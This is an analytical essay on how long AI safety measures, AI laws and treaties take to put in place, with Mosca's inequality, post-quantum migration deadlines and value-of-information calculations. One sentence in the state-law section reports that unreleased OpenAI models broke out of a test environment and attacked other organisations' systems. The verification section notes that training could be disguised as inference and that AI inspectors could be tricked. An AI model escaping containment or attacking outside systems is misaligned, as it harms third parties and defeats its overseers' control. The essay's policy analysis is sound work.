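Methods for verifying what AI hardware is running are at an early stage. Anthropic took six months to build a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, and the prototype runs on the company's live systems. A scheme that depends on security features in the chips themselves is less developed. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard from the company OPAQUE that would let weights run only on approved machines. Its public demonstration in September 2026 used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

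For comparison, *Compute at Scale* (2023) found that experienced builders typically completed large conventional data centres in under a year, and that lower security requirements made the work faster.

| Measure | Lead time | Source | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 misuse classifiers and security controls | 20 months | Anthropic | Completed; may include waiting time |
| Automated red-teaming | 7.5 months | Anthropic | Completed; company judged its own result |
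| Systematic alignment assessments | 7 months planned | Anthropic | Partly met, then retired |
| Software check on which weights are running | 6 months | Anthropic | Working prototype |
| Isolated research environment | 6 weeks planned, 6 months taken | Anthropic | Prototype without matching physical security |
| Conventional large data centre | Under 1 year | *Compute at Scale* | Industry experience up to 2023 |
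| Security features in AI chips | "Years" | Thiergart and colleagues | Expert judgement |
| SL5 for inference only | Not stated | RAND | Proven technology; detailed design still to do |
| Option of SL5 for an AI company | About 2 to 4 years, then up to 6 months to activate | Thiergart and colleagues | Target |
| Research and development for SL5 | 5 years | *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | Rough estimate in a forum post |

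### Optimism

Planners often estimate each step separately and forget that testing must wait for the slowest one. Suppose the chips, the building and the staff each have an 80% chance of being ready on time. If the delays are independent, the chance that all three will be ready on time is 0.8³, or about 51%. Planners should therefore ask for a range of dates, including the date by which the whole measure is 90% likely to work.

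Successful prototypes can also make estimates too optimistic. Anthropic's isolated environment was useful for measuring lost productivity, but the physical security it lacked was probably among the slowest parts to build, so six months would be far too short an estimate of the lead time for isolation. Past results can mislead too, because a company can meet a deadline by reducing what it promised to deliver. Anthropic also chose its own goals, which it describes as ambitious but achievable. Its record is probably better than the field's would be, especially for measures that no company would volunteer to finish by a fixed date.

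### Dependence on suppliers and governments

Some of the longest delays are outside the developer's control. Builders may finish a data centre in a year and then have no electricity for it. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* cites a report that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, is sold out beyond 2030. A company that needs a new gas plant could therefore wait longer for a turbine than for the data centre, unless it finds a site that already has power.

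Analysts disagree about which suppliers of chips and components a secure facility can use. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a US project built from existing supplies could contain Chinese sabotage devices, and that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years. The problem extends to AI chips, which are mostly made and packaged in Taiwan. Thiergart agrees that the supply chain is a risk but thinks there is no time to move it, and would rely on other controls to compensate. The lead time for SL5 depends heavily on whether inspection and testing can find tampered parts. If they can, a company can start with parts already on sale. Otherwise, it must add the time needed to create new suppliers.

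Governments control other steps. The strongest network encryption devices are available only to government agencies and their contractors, and adequate vetting may require new legal powers. Official standards are also unfinished. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, was still an initial public draft in July. Security is harder when a company wants to protect its research ideas as well as its weights. An employee can memorise an idea that fits in a few lines of code, so limiting the data that leaves the building offers little protection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* therefore considers isolated facilities and restrictions on travel and communication, and says some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

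### AI assistance

AI can greatly shorten some of these steps, as the red-teaming result shows, but the effect on total lead time depends on which steps are on the critical path. In the invented schedule, research, design and testing account for 2.75 of the five years. If AI made these steps four times faster, they would take about eight months, and the lead time would fall from five years to just under three. Even if AI made them instantaneous, the chips and activation would still take 2.25 years.

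AI may also help engineers design the chips, so procurement could take less than two years. Manufacturing, deliveries and background checks seem harder to speed up, and a chipmaker that can design security features faster may still not prioritize them. A planner who applies the speed-up seen in software to the entire project would therefore underestimate how long the measure will take.

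## Estimating how long laws and international agreements take

Laws and treaties also take time, and how long depends on legislatures, regulators and foreign governments. A typical law goes through four stages: proposal, adoption, entry into force and enforcement. A law does little to restrain an unwilling company until an authority can investigate and impose fines, although public debate tends to treat adoption as the end. For the EU's rules on the most capable AI models, those powers took effect more than two years after adoption.

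### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by how risky their uses are, and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The dates below come from a chronology by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (2024) and from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes recent postponements.

| Stage | Date | Time since proposal |
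|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the act | 21 April 2021 | |
| Parliament and Council agree on its content | December 2023 | 2 years 8 months |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Enforcement of those rules starts | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
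| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models matter most for capability thresholds. A law proposed in December 2026 that followed the same schedule as those rules would be enforceable in early 2032, and some models would have extra time to comply. The AI Act gives models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027, according to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

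However, the 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The Council, which represents national governments, added provisions on general-purpose AI to its negotiating position in December 2022. Enforcement began three years and eight months later. Legislators can therefore save time by adding new rules to a bill already under consideration.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, attributes the later delays to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Companies needed the standards to know how to comply, and the authorities were needed to supervise them. Parliamentary debate had little to do with these delays, so a planner who counted only the legislative steps would have missed the part of the process that took longest to finish.

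The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, and Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Companies now know when to be ready, but if the standards are late again, legislators will have to pass another amendment or let the rules apply before companies know how to meet them.

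Even routine steps can take longer than expected. In March 2024, when only legal and linguistic checks and a formal vote remained, the Future of Privacy Forum expected the act to be published in May, but it was published on 12 July.

### Codes of practice and state laws

The EU filled in some of the detail for general-purpose models through a voluntary Code of Practice. Drafting began in September 2024, and the act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025. According to a timeline from the law firm Arendt, the code came out on 10 July, and the Commission and the EU's AI Board confirmed it as adequate on 1 August, one day before the rules it explains took effect. Experts wrote this detailed text in about nine months, but only because the act already existed. Enforcement of the underlying rules began almost 13 months after the code was published.

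US states have moved faster with narrower laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety policy and follow it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, just under a year after its introduction. But Newsom had vetoed Wiener's more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction, California took almost two years to bring a law into effect.

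New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after negotiating changes that the legislature still had to enact. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction.

Both states could draw on safety policies that companies had already written. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes how companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write them, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, so at least eight of the twenty had not. The voluntary policies gave legislators tested wording, but the least keen companies were slow to adopt them.

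These laws also leave gaps. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident, according to an August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It was still pending in August, as was a May 2025 federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

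Estimates of lead times can easily leave out pending and failed bills, because only laws that passed have a complete set of dates. Suppose a planner gives a bill a 40% chance of ever passing and, if it passes, an 80% chance of being enforceable within three years. The bill then has a 32% chance (0.4 × 0.8) of being enforceable within three years, whereas an estimate based only on laws that passed would give 80%.

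### Treaties and verification

International agreements add two more steps, since countries usually have to ratify a treaty after signing it and each wants some way to check that the others are complying. Nuclear test bans are a useful example because negotiators pursued them both with and without a way to verify compliance.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a nuclear test ban in 1958 but got stuck on inspections. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks, and it entered into force that October. They managed this by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to distinguish from earthquakes at a distance. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

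A ban on all tests took far longer. An international group of scientists began designing a global seismic monitoring system in 1976, and preparing for verification took about two decades. Formal negotiations started in 1994 and took less than three years, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Thirty years later it is still not in force and may never be, although most of its monitoring stations are running.

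The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is closer to the best case. Governments signed a general convention in March 1985 and the protocol in September 1987. The protocol entered into force in January 1989, less than four years after the convention was signed. Few companies made the chemicals, and governments could count production and trade. The first version required only a 50% cut in the main chemicals, but it included a procedure for tightening the limits, which the parties soon used.

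AI has some of the same advantages, since few companies make advanced chips or train the most capable models. But counting chips does not reveal what they are used for. A limit on particular kinds of AI research would be closer to a ban on underground nuclear tests, because the forbidden activity would be hidden among permitted ones.

### How crises shorten the process

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress could act that fast partly because officials had sought many of the same powers before the attacks. As a precaution, Congress set expiry dates for several of the surveillance powers, but it then repeatedly renewed them. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which had been running for years, went beyond what one of those provisions allowed.

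A milder kind of urgency can work better. The EU regulation that postponed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, citing an "urgent need". The ban applied from 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the package. The subject was narrow, and the AI Act already had a list of banned practices to extend. Even so, legislators left difficult judgements for later. A provider can avoid the ban by having "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and what counts as adequate will depend on the system and the state of the art.

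The Institute for Progress worries that an AI emergency would produce cruder rules. Its main example is a proposed federal ban on new AI data centres, which would slow dangerous research but also take computing power away from defensive work. New York has paused permits for new hyperscale data centres, and 14 states were considering moratoria in August. Legislators under pressure need a bill they can pass within weeks, and a broad ban is much easier to draft than a limit on specific research activities.

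### Ranges for planning

Each range below covers the time from a formal proposal, or from the decision to act where there is no bill, until the measure takes effect. The ranges are judgements based on a handful of cases, so the longer figures are plausible delays, not upper limits.

| Instrument | Range | Main cases |
|---|---|---|
| Order under an existing legal power | Weeks to several months | US Defense Production Act, discussed below |
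| Voluntary company commitments | 6 months to more than 2 years | Seoul commitments |
| Code of practice under an existing law | 9 months to 2 years | EU Code of Practice |
| Narrow amendment to an existing law | 8 to 18 months | EU postponement and image ban |
| State law on transparency | 1 to 2 years | SB 53, RAISE Act |
| New comprehensive law | 4 to 7 years | EU AI Act |
| Non-binding international framework | 1 to 3 years | UN process, discussed below |
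| Treaty with verification | 4 to 10 years or more, possibly never | Montreal Protocol, nuclear test bans |

The quickest instruments all depend on something that already exists, such as a legal power, a law to amend or a published policy to copy. Governments can therefore do much of the slow work before they know whether they will need it.

### What governments can prepare beforehand

Reporting duties are a sensible place to start, because a regulator needs past data to recognise a sudden change. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research, to report incidents, and to publish the documents that describe how their models should behave. It would leave more detailed measurements voluntary, including how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI. Leaving these voluntary would make the law easier to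 pass, but the companies with the most worrying figures would have the most reason to withhold them.

Technical staff also take time to recruit. The Institute for Progress recommends 184 staff and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Some of the staff would work inside AI companies, and the centre would have a direct line to a senior official. In July 2026, almost two years after the AI Act entered into force, the EU adopted a regulation that still had to call for enough permanent technical experts at the AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

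A standby power is legal authority that a government holds in reserve for a specified event. The Defense Production Act, a US law from 1950, served this purpose for AI. An executive order in October 2023 called for its use, and by January 2024 the government was using it to collect information privately from leading developers. Officials proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalised it. The old law let the government start quickly, but the reporting arrangement did not last without its own rule or statute.

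Standby powers could be misused, because nobody knows who will be in office when the event occurs. Legislators can reduce this risk by defining the event in advance, limiting what the power covers, and making it lapse within weeks unless they vote to extend it. The PATRIOT Act's history suggests that an expiry date alone is a weak safeguard, since legislators often find it easier to renew a power than to reconsider it.

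Verification is likely to take longest. The Institute for Progress describes four main approaches:

- Meters outside the chips could record power use and infer whether a data centre is training models or running them.
- Security features inside the chips could confirm what they are running.
- Inspectors could rerun a small sample of a data centre's work and compare the results, much as tax authorities audit a sample of returns.
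- A trusted AI system could inspect confidential data, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

None of the methods for verifying compliance with an AI agreement is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. A company might disguise training as ordinary use by altering its pattern of power consumption, and attackers might trick an AI inspector.

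The Institute for Progress proposes a consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to set deadlines, fund prototypes and build a fully verifiable data centre. Researchers also need hardware to test and break. One rack-scale system can cost more than $3 million, and a good prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions. In a proposed competition, teams would each run a small cluster under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching others. This would also help diplomats draft agreements, because they could learn which promises can be checked. A rule that allows only running finished models looks feasible, but a rule that allows further training only to make models safer may be impossible to verify even in principle.

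There is a trade-off between building these tools quickly and getting other countries to trust them. The Institute for Progress accepts that US involvement could reduce foreign confidence, but thinks speed probably matters more than international participation at the start. Starting quickly may not save time overall, because if China will not accept an American system, negotiators will have to spend the time later on redesign or joint testing. Its report also recommends that the two countries begin discussing which verification technologies they would use, which seems worth doing before engineers settle the designs.

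If governments needed an agreement before the tools were ready, they would have to rely on intelligence agencies, large-scale inspections or closing data centres. They would probably reach a blunter agreement, as in 1963, or fail to reach one.

### The UN's one-year target

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to develop it within a year, with independent oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he formally asked countries only to "begin discussions". The proposed framework includes common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models.

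The UN's recent record suggests that a year is enough to agree on a text but not to build a working system of oversight. According to a UN chronology, agreements in 2024 gave the organisation its mandate on AI governance. The General Assembly created a scientific panel in 2025, and UN India reports that its 40 members were in place by the 2026 AI summit in India. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in July 2026, almost two years after the mandate. These steps produced a panel and a forum but no binding limits. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the deadline.

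A one-year target could still be useful if countries treat it as a deadline for agreeing on shared definitions, incident reports and testing methods. They could do this without waiting for verification technology, and a later treaty could build on the results, as the Montreal Protocol built on the 1985 Vienna Convention. Independent oversight is harder because it would require trained inspectors, access to models, and tools that mostly don't exist yet.

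Some governments are looking for quicker routes. At the same summit, Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that AI models should be sold only if buyers can cut them off in an emergency. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should be required to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on AI security, before entering a market. A country can set such conditions without waiting for others to ratify an agreement, but a developer might decline to sell to a small country that set them alone.

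## Working out when to start

A planner can work out a start date from a forecast of when the threshold will be crossed and an estimate of the lead time. If work begins at time s and takes d years, the measure is ready at s + d and is late if the crossing comes first. The chance of being late is therefore F(s + d), where F(t) is the forecast probability that the crossing happens by time t.

The latest acceptable start is Q(a) − d, where a is the largest chance of lateness the planner can tolerate, Q(a) is the date at which F reaches a, and d is the lead time.

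### A fixed lead time

The table applies this rule to the five-year measure, using Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts from March 2026. The two forecasts concern different thresholds, so the more suitable column depends on which threshold worries the planner. Kokotajlo's 20% figure is an estimate from neighbouring points on his curve.

| Tolerated chance of being late | Latest start on Kokotajlo's forecast | Latest start on Ord's forecast |
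|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2024 |
| 20% | 2023 | March 2026 |
| 50% | 2025 | 2033 |

By December 2026, all of these dates have passed except the one for a planner who uses the later forecast and accepts an even chance of failure. On Ord's forecast, a planner who starts in December instead of March has about a 22% chance of being late, even after allowing for the nine months that passed without the threshold being crossed.

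If the start date has already passed, the planner can no longer get the reliability they wanted. Starting may still be worthwhile, since the measure costs only 5 units and would save far more on average under either forecast. But the planner should also try to recover some of the lost time. They could pay to shorten the slowest steps, protect the most valuable assets first, or put a weaker measure in place while the full one is being built. A government could also try to delay the crossing by slowing AI development.

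### An uncertain lead time

Lead times are uncertain too. The planner can work out the chance of being late for each possible lead time, then average those chances, weighting each by how likely that lead time is.

Suppose a measure started in March 2026 is equally likely to take three, five or ten years. Ord's forecast gives roughly a 10%, 20% and 42% chance that the threshold is crossed within those periods, so the overall chance that the measure is late is their average, 24%. The ten-year case contributes more than half of that. Cutting it to seven years would lower the overall chance to about 20%, whereas cutting the three-year case to one year would lower it only to about 22%. A planner with money to speed up the work should therefore spend it on reducing the delays that could make the measure take ten years.

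The uncertainty matters more to a cautious planner. A planner who accepts a 10% chance of being late had to start in 2024 if the lead time was fixed at five years, but in about 2022 with the three possible lead times. One of those two extra years comes from the higher average lead time, now six years, and the other comes from the spread.

This calculation assumes that the lead time and the crossing date are independent, which they may not be. If AI progress is fast, AI may help engineers finish the measure sooner, which would offset some of the danger. But a boom in AI also raises demand for chips, electricity and security specialists, so the measure might take longest when the crossing comes early.

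### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have faced the same problem for years. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could solve many of them. No such machine is known to exist, and nobody can say when one will. Post-quantum cryptography uses methods that should resist quantum computers too, but organisations need years to find and replace every use of the vulnerable ones.

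The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the question of when to start to three numbers:

- x is the number of years the data must stay secret.
- y is the number of years the migration will take.
- z is the number of years until a code-breaking computer exists.

If x + y > z, the migration is already late. The secrecy period counts because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and store it until a machine can decrypt it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already doing this, in an advisory quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

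Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years, needs 7 years to migrate to new encryption, and expects a code-breaking computer in 12 years. Since 10 + 7 is five more than 12, the hospital is starting five years too late. Records it encrypts with the old method in the next two years will no longer be sensitive when the computer arrives. Records it encrypts that way during the remaining five years of the migration will still be sensitive when attackers can read them, and the hospital cannot retrieve copies that attackers have already made.

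Mosca's inequality is the start-date rule with a secrecy period added to the lead time. It uses a single number for z, the time until a code-breaking computer exists, but a planner can choose that number from a probability distribution. If the hospital will tolerate only a 10% risk, z should be the time until such a computer is 10% likely to exist.

The secrecy period also matters for some AI safeguards. A rival who steals a research idea in 2026 may still benefit from it in 2029, so a company worried about AI crossing a capability threshold in 2029 needs to protect its ideas well before then. The secrecy period doesn't apply to a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, which only has to be working when somebody makes one.

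### Official migration deadlines

Governments have set deadlines for migrating to post-quantum cryptography without knowing when a code-breaking quantum computer will arrive. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a June executive order, covers the most important systems of US civilian agencies. Two days later, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, by US budget director Russell Vought (2026), gave agencies a schedule that runs to 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a similar schedule. Otto (2026) reports the dates for national security systems and Google in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

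| Organisation | Task | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | Buy only quantum-resistant products | From 1 January 2027 | Otto |
| UK organisations | Find vulnerable systems and write a plan | 2028 | NCSC |
| Google | Migrate its own encryption | 2029 | Otto |
| US civilian agencies | Migrate key establishment in the most important systems | 31 December 2030 | White House |
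| US civilian agencies | Migrate digital signatures in the same systems | 31 December 2031 | White House |
| UK organisations | Finish high-priority upgrades | 2031 | NCSC |
| US civilian agencies and UK organisations | Migrate everything else | 2035 | Vought, NCSC |

Key establishment is how two computers agree on a secret key, and a digital signature proves who sent a message. Mosca's inequality suggests a reason to migrate key establishment before digital signatures. An attacker who records an exchange of keys can use it to read the messages years later, but a forged signature is useful mostly while people still trust the old method. Vought also tells agencies to prioritize systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2030.

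Still, the deadlines look late for secrets that must be kept for many years. Vought writes that a code-breaking computer may arrive "in the coming decade". Even if it came at the end of that decade, in mid-2036, data encrypted with the old methods at the end of 2030 would be safe only if it stopped being sensitive within five and a half years. Many diplomatic and medical secrets last longer than that. The stated aim is to reduce "as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030, which suggests that the limit is how fast agencies can work.

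### A danger from another direction

The threat to encryption changed in December 2026, before any code-breaking quantum computer was known to exist. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always been there. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and the US post-quantum standards do not have them. Both companies still brought forward their own migration, which had been several years away, and now plan to finish by the end of June 2027, and sooner for their critical systems.

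Most migration plans were built around the arrival of a quantum computer, and AI systems that discover new mathematics were a separate line of research, but the two dangers may be connected. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British agency's technology chief confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but would not say whether it involved quantum computers. If an attacker needs a quantum computer to exploit the weaknesses, AI has brought the expected danger closer. If an ordinary computer is enough, the danger does not depend on when a quantum computer arrives, which is what the forecasts tried to predict.

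In either case, F should cover every way the loss could happen. Suppose a planner sees a 10% chance that a quantum computer will break a system's encryption before the migration is finished, and an independent 10% chance that something else will. The chance of being late is then 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), almost twice the chance from quantum computers alone. Similarly, an AI forecaster who watches only the leading chatbots for the ability to help make biological weapons could miss a specialised biology model that gains that ability first.

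The people who had begun migrating because of quantum computers were still better off, because the new standards rest on different mathematics. A measure that works against several dangers can be worth starting even when the forecast that prompted it covers only one.

The two companies' new schedule also shows that a lead time partly reflects how urgent people think the work is. Work that was several years from completion is now due within seven months of the announcement. This is only a plan, and both companies are young and have large engineering teams. A government department that depends on decades-old equipment probably can't speed up by nearly as much.

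### Slow and fast parts

A planner can often divide a measure into a slow part that begins now and a fast part that waits for a trigger. In cryptography, the slow part is building cryptographic agility, the ability to change algorithms with little disruption. In Vought's description, agencies inventory every place they use cryptography, preferably with automated tools. They move the choice of algorithm from the program to a settings file, adopt software libraries that accept new algorithms as plug-ins, and make sure their key-management systems can handle new kinds of key. They also replace equipment that cannot be upgraded. An administrator can then change the algorithm on a running service without waiting for a new version of the software.

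Any step that takes longer than the warning the trigger is likely to give belongs in the slow part. Outsiders had a little over four months' notice that AI could do serious cryptographic research. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Four months is far too short to replace old equipment, but it may be enough to change settings on systems already built to switch algorithms.

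Dividing a measure into a slow part and a fast part lets the planner postpone some of the cost, and perhaps avoid it entirely. It does not allow a later start, because both parts still have to fit between the decision and the crossing.

Whether that gain is worth the risk depends on the kind of cost. Suppose that, in the running example, preparation takes four and a half years and costs 2 units, while activation takes six months and costs the other 3. Holding back activation then saves at most 3 units. On Ord's forecast, the crossing has about an 80% chance of coming after the measure could have been ready, so a 10% risk that the trigger gives less than six months' warning adds an expected loss of 8 units (0.1 × 0.8 × 100). That exceeds the saving, so this planner should activate the measure as soon as preparation is finished.

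Suppose the measure also slows down research once it is active, at a loss of 3 units a year. If the crossing is ten years away when preparation ends, holding back activation saves about 30 units. That would justify even a 30% risk of too little warning, which amounts to a loss of 24 units. Security Level 5 is probably a measure of this kind, so Thiergart and colleagues want companies to prepare it now but activate it only when they choose to.

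### The costs of starting too early and too late

In the running example, delaying by a year saves relatively little. If money earns 5% a year, postponing a cost of 5 units saves 0.25 units, and skipping a year of maintenance might save another 0.25. But the delay also adds a year in which the threshold could be crossed before the measure is ready. For a measure started in December 2026, that year would be 2032, and Kokotajlo's and Ord's March forecasts both put the probability of a crossing that year at around 5%. The expected loss from the delay is therefore about 5 units, which is ten times the saving and as much as the whole measure costs.

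Waiting would be better if the probability for that extra year were below 0.5%, as it might be for a threshold that most forecasters place many decades away. It would also be better if the measure could prevent a loss of no more than 10 units.

A planner may also hesitate to start a measure with a short useful life, since it might become obsolete before the crossing. Delaying it by a year trades the first year of protection for an extra year at the end. If the measure lasts seven years, this is a bad trade under either forecast, because a crossing is more likely in 2032 than in 2039. A planner who expected the yearly probability to keep rising through the 2030s could reasonably start later.

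The larger risk of starting early is building the wrong thing. In the same week as the NSA's advisory, Anthropic published a separate attack that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. The attack poses no practical danger, but Otto reports that the company is now "somewhat less confident" in those standards over the long run. Organisations that migrated early may have to migrate again. They can reduce this risk with a hybrid system that combines an old algorithm with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. However, Vought warns that hybrids are complicated and expensive to run.

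AI safeguards may become outdated even faster. Ord points out in his Forethought essay that the leading companies, core technologies and political climate may be different by 2035, and that large language models did not exist nine years before the essay appeared. A safeguard designed around one company's present models could be useless by 2035. Trained inspectors and secure buildings are more likely to remain useful, so work on them is safer to start early.

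A late start can also make the measure itself more expensive. Vought tells agencies to combine post-quantum upgrades with planned hardware replacements and moves to cloud services, because this keeps costs down. An agency that starts late has to discard working equipment instead of replacing each machine when it wears out, and has to compete with everyone else for the same engineers. Similarly, Ord expects research and policy work on AI safety to be more neglected now than later, so an extra person or grant may achieve more if it comes early.

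## Testing whether a more precise date would change the decision

Forecasts of AI thresholds change often, and so do start dates calculated from them. Before paying for a better forecast, or arguing over whose forecast is right, a planner can check whether a different date would lead to a different choice, since often it would not.

### The sensitivity test

The planner first lists the options, including cheaper and partial ones, and then finds the break-even probability. The best option changes when the chance of crossing the threshold within the window passes this value. If credible forecasts fall on both sides of it, a more precise forecast could change the decision. If they all fall on one side, the planner can act without knowing which is right.

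Suppose credible forecasters put the chance of a crossing within the window at 20% to 50%. Under the cost-loss rule, a measure that works immediately, costs 5 units and prevents a loss of 100 has a break-even probability of 5%, so all the forecasters would adopt it. If the measure cost 40 units, the break-even probability would be 40%, and they would disagree about whether to adopt it.

Another option can end that disagreement. Suppose a partial measure costs 5 units and prevents half the loss. If p is the probability of a crossing, the expected cost is 100p units for doing nothing, 5 + 50p for the partial measure, and 40 for the full measure. The partial measure has the lowest expected cost whenever p is between 10% and 70%, so a forecaster at 20% and one at 50% would both choose it. For a planner who trusts those two equally, having this option lowers the expected cost from 35 units to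 22.5. If the full measure were the only one available, learning which forecaster was right would lower it to 30, so this planner gains more from finding a cheaper measure than from settling the argument about dates.

The planner should test a wider range of probabilities than forecasters have published, because forecasters can share an error and often change their minds.

### What perfect knowledge would be worth

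The value of information is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker knew something beforehand. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains that information has value only if it changes the decision. Its example is a health policy that is worth adopting if it averts more than 500 strokes. Even a good study that raised the estimate from 700 to 900 would have no value for that decision, because the policy was already worth adopting.

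Suppose a planner could learn for certain whether the crossing will fall within the window. Without that knowledge, the planner follows the cost-loss rule, so the average expense is min(C, pL), the smaller of the measure's cost and the expected loss. With the knowledge, the planner pays C only when a crossing is coming, so the average expense is pC. The difference is what the knowledge is worth:

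Value of perfect information = min(C, pL) − pC

The table applies the formula to a loss of 100 units and a 20% chance of a crossing.

| Cost of measure | Best choice without knowing | Average expense without knowing | Average expense with knowledge | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Act | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 | Either | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 40 | Do nothing | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 80 | Do nothing | 20 | 16 | 4 |

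Knowing the date is worth little when the measure is cheap, because the planner would adopt it anyway and could save at most the measure's cost, C, by learning that it was unnecessary. It is also worth little when the measure costs almost as much as the loss, L, because acting in time then saves hardly anything. This knowledge is most valuable when p equals C/L, because the planner then has no reason to prefer either choice and a mistake in either direction is expensive.

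Weather forecasts are most useful at the same point. *Predictability and economic value* reports that five-day rain forecasts gave users with a C/L of about 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts. Users with a C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. Many real precautions have a low C/L, such as 0.02 to 0.05 for those taken by orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

Forecasts that give probabilities help more of these users than a single forecast does. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared a single forecast with an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that together give a probability. For unusually warm weather one day ahead, the single forecast was useful only at ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble was useful between 0.01 and 0.71. The running example has a ratio of 0.05, so a user like that would have benefited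 only from the ensemble.

The formula gives an upper limit because research usually changes the probability that a crossing will fall within the window, and rarely settles whether it will. For the planner who trusts the 20% and 50% forecasters equally and is considering the 40-unit measure, perfect knowledge would be worth 21 units, but learning which forecaster was right would be worth only 5. For the 5-unit measure, learning which forecaster was right would be worth nothing, since the planner would act either way.

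The formula also assumes that the planner learns the answer before having to choose. For the five-year measure in the running example, knowing whether it would be ready in time would reduce expected loss by about 1 unit under Ord's March forecast and 2.5 under Kokotajlo's, but waiting a year to find out would add about 5 units.

### Which decisions are sensitive

| Decision | Sensitivity to the date | Change in the forecast that could alter it |
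|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules | Low | Near-certainty that the threshold is many decades away |
| Research portfolio | Low, except for large changes | Moving from confidence in one date range to confidence in another |
| Long construction project | Low if cheap, high if expensive | Much more or less probability between completion and obsolescence |
| Career choice | Often high | A different chance of a crossing during training |
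| Costly pause | High | A move across the break-even probability |

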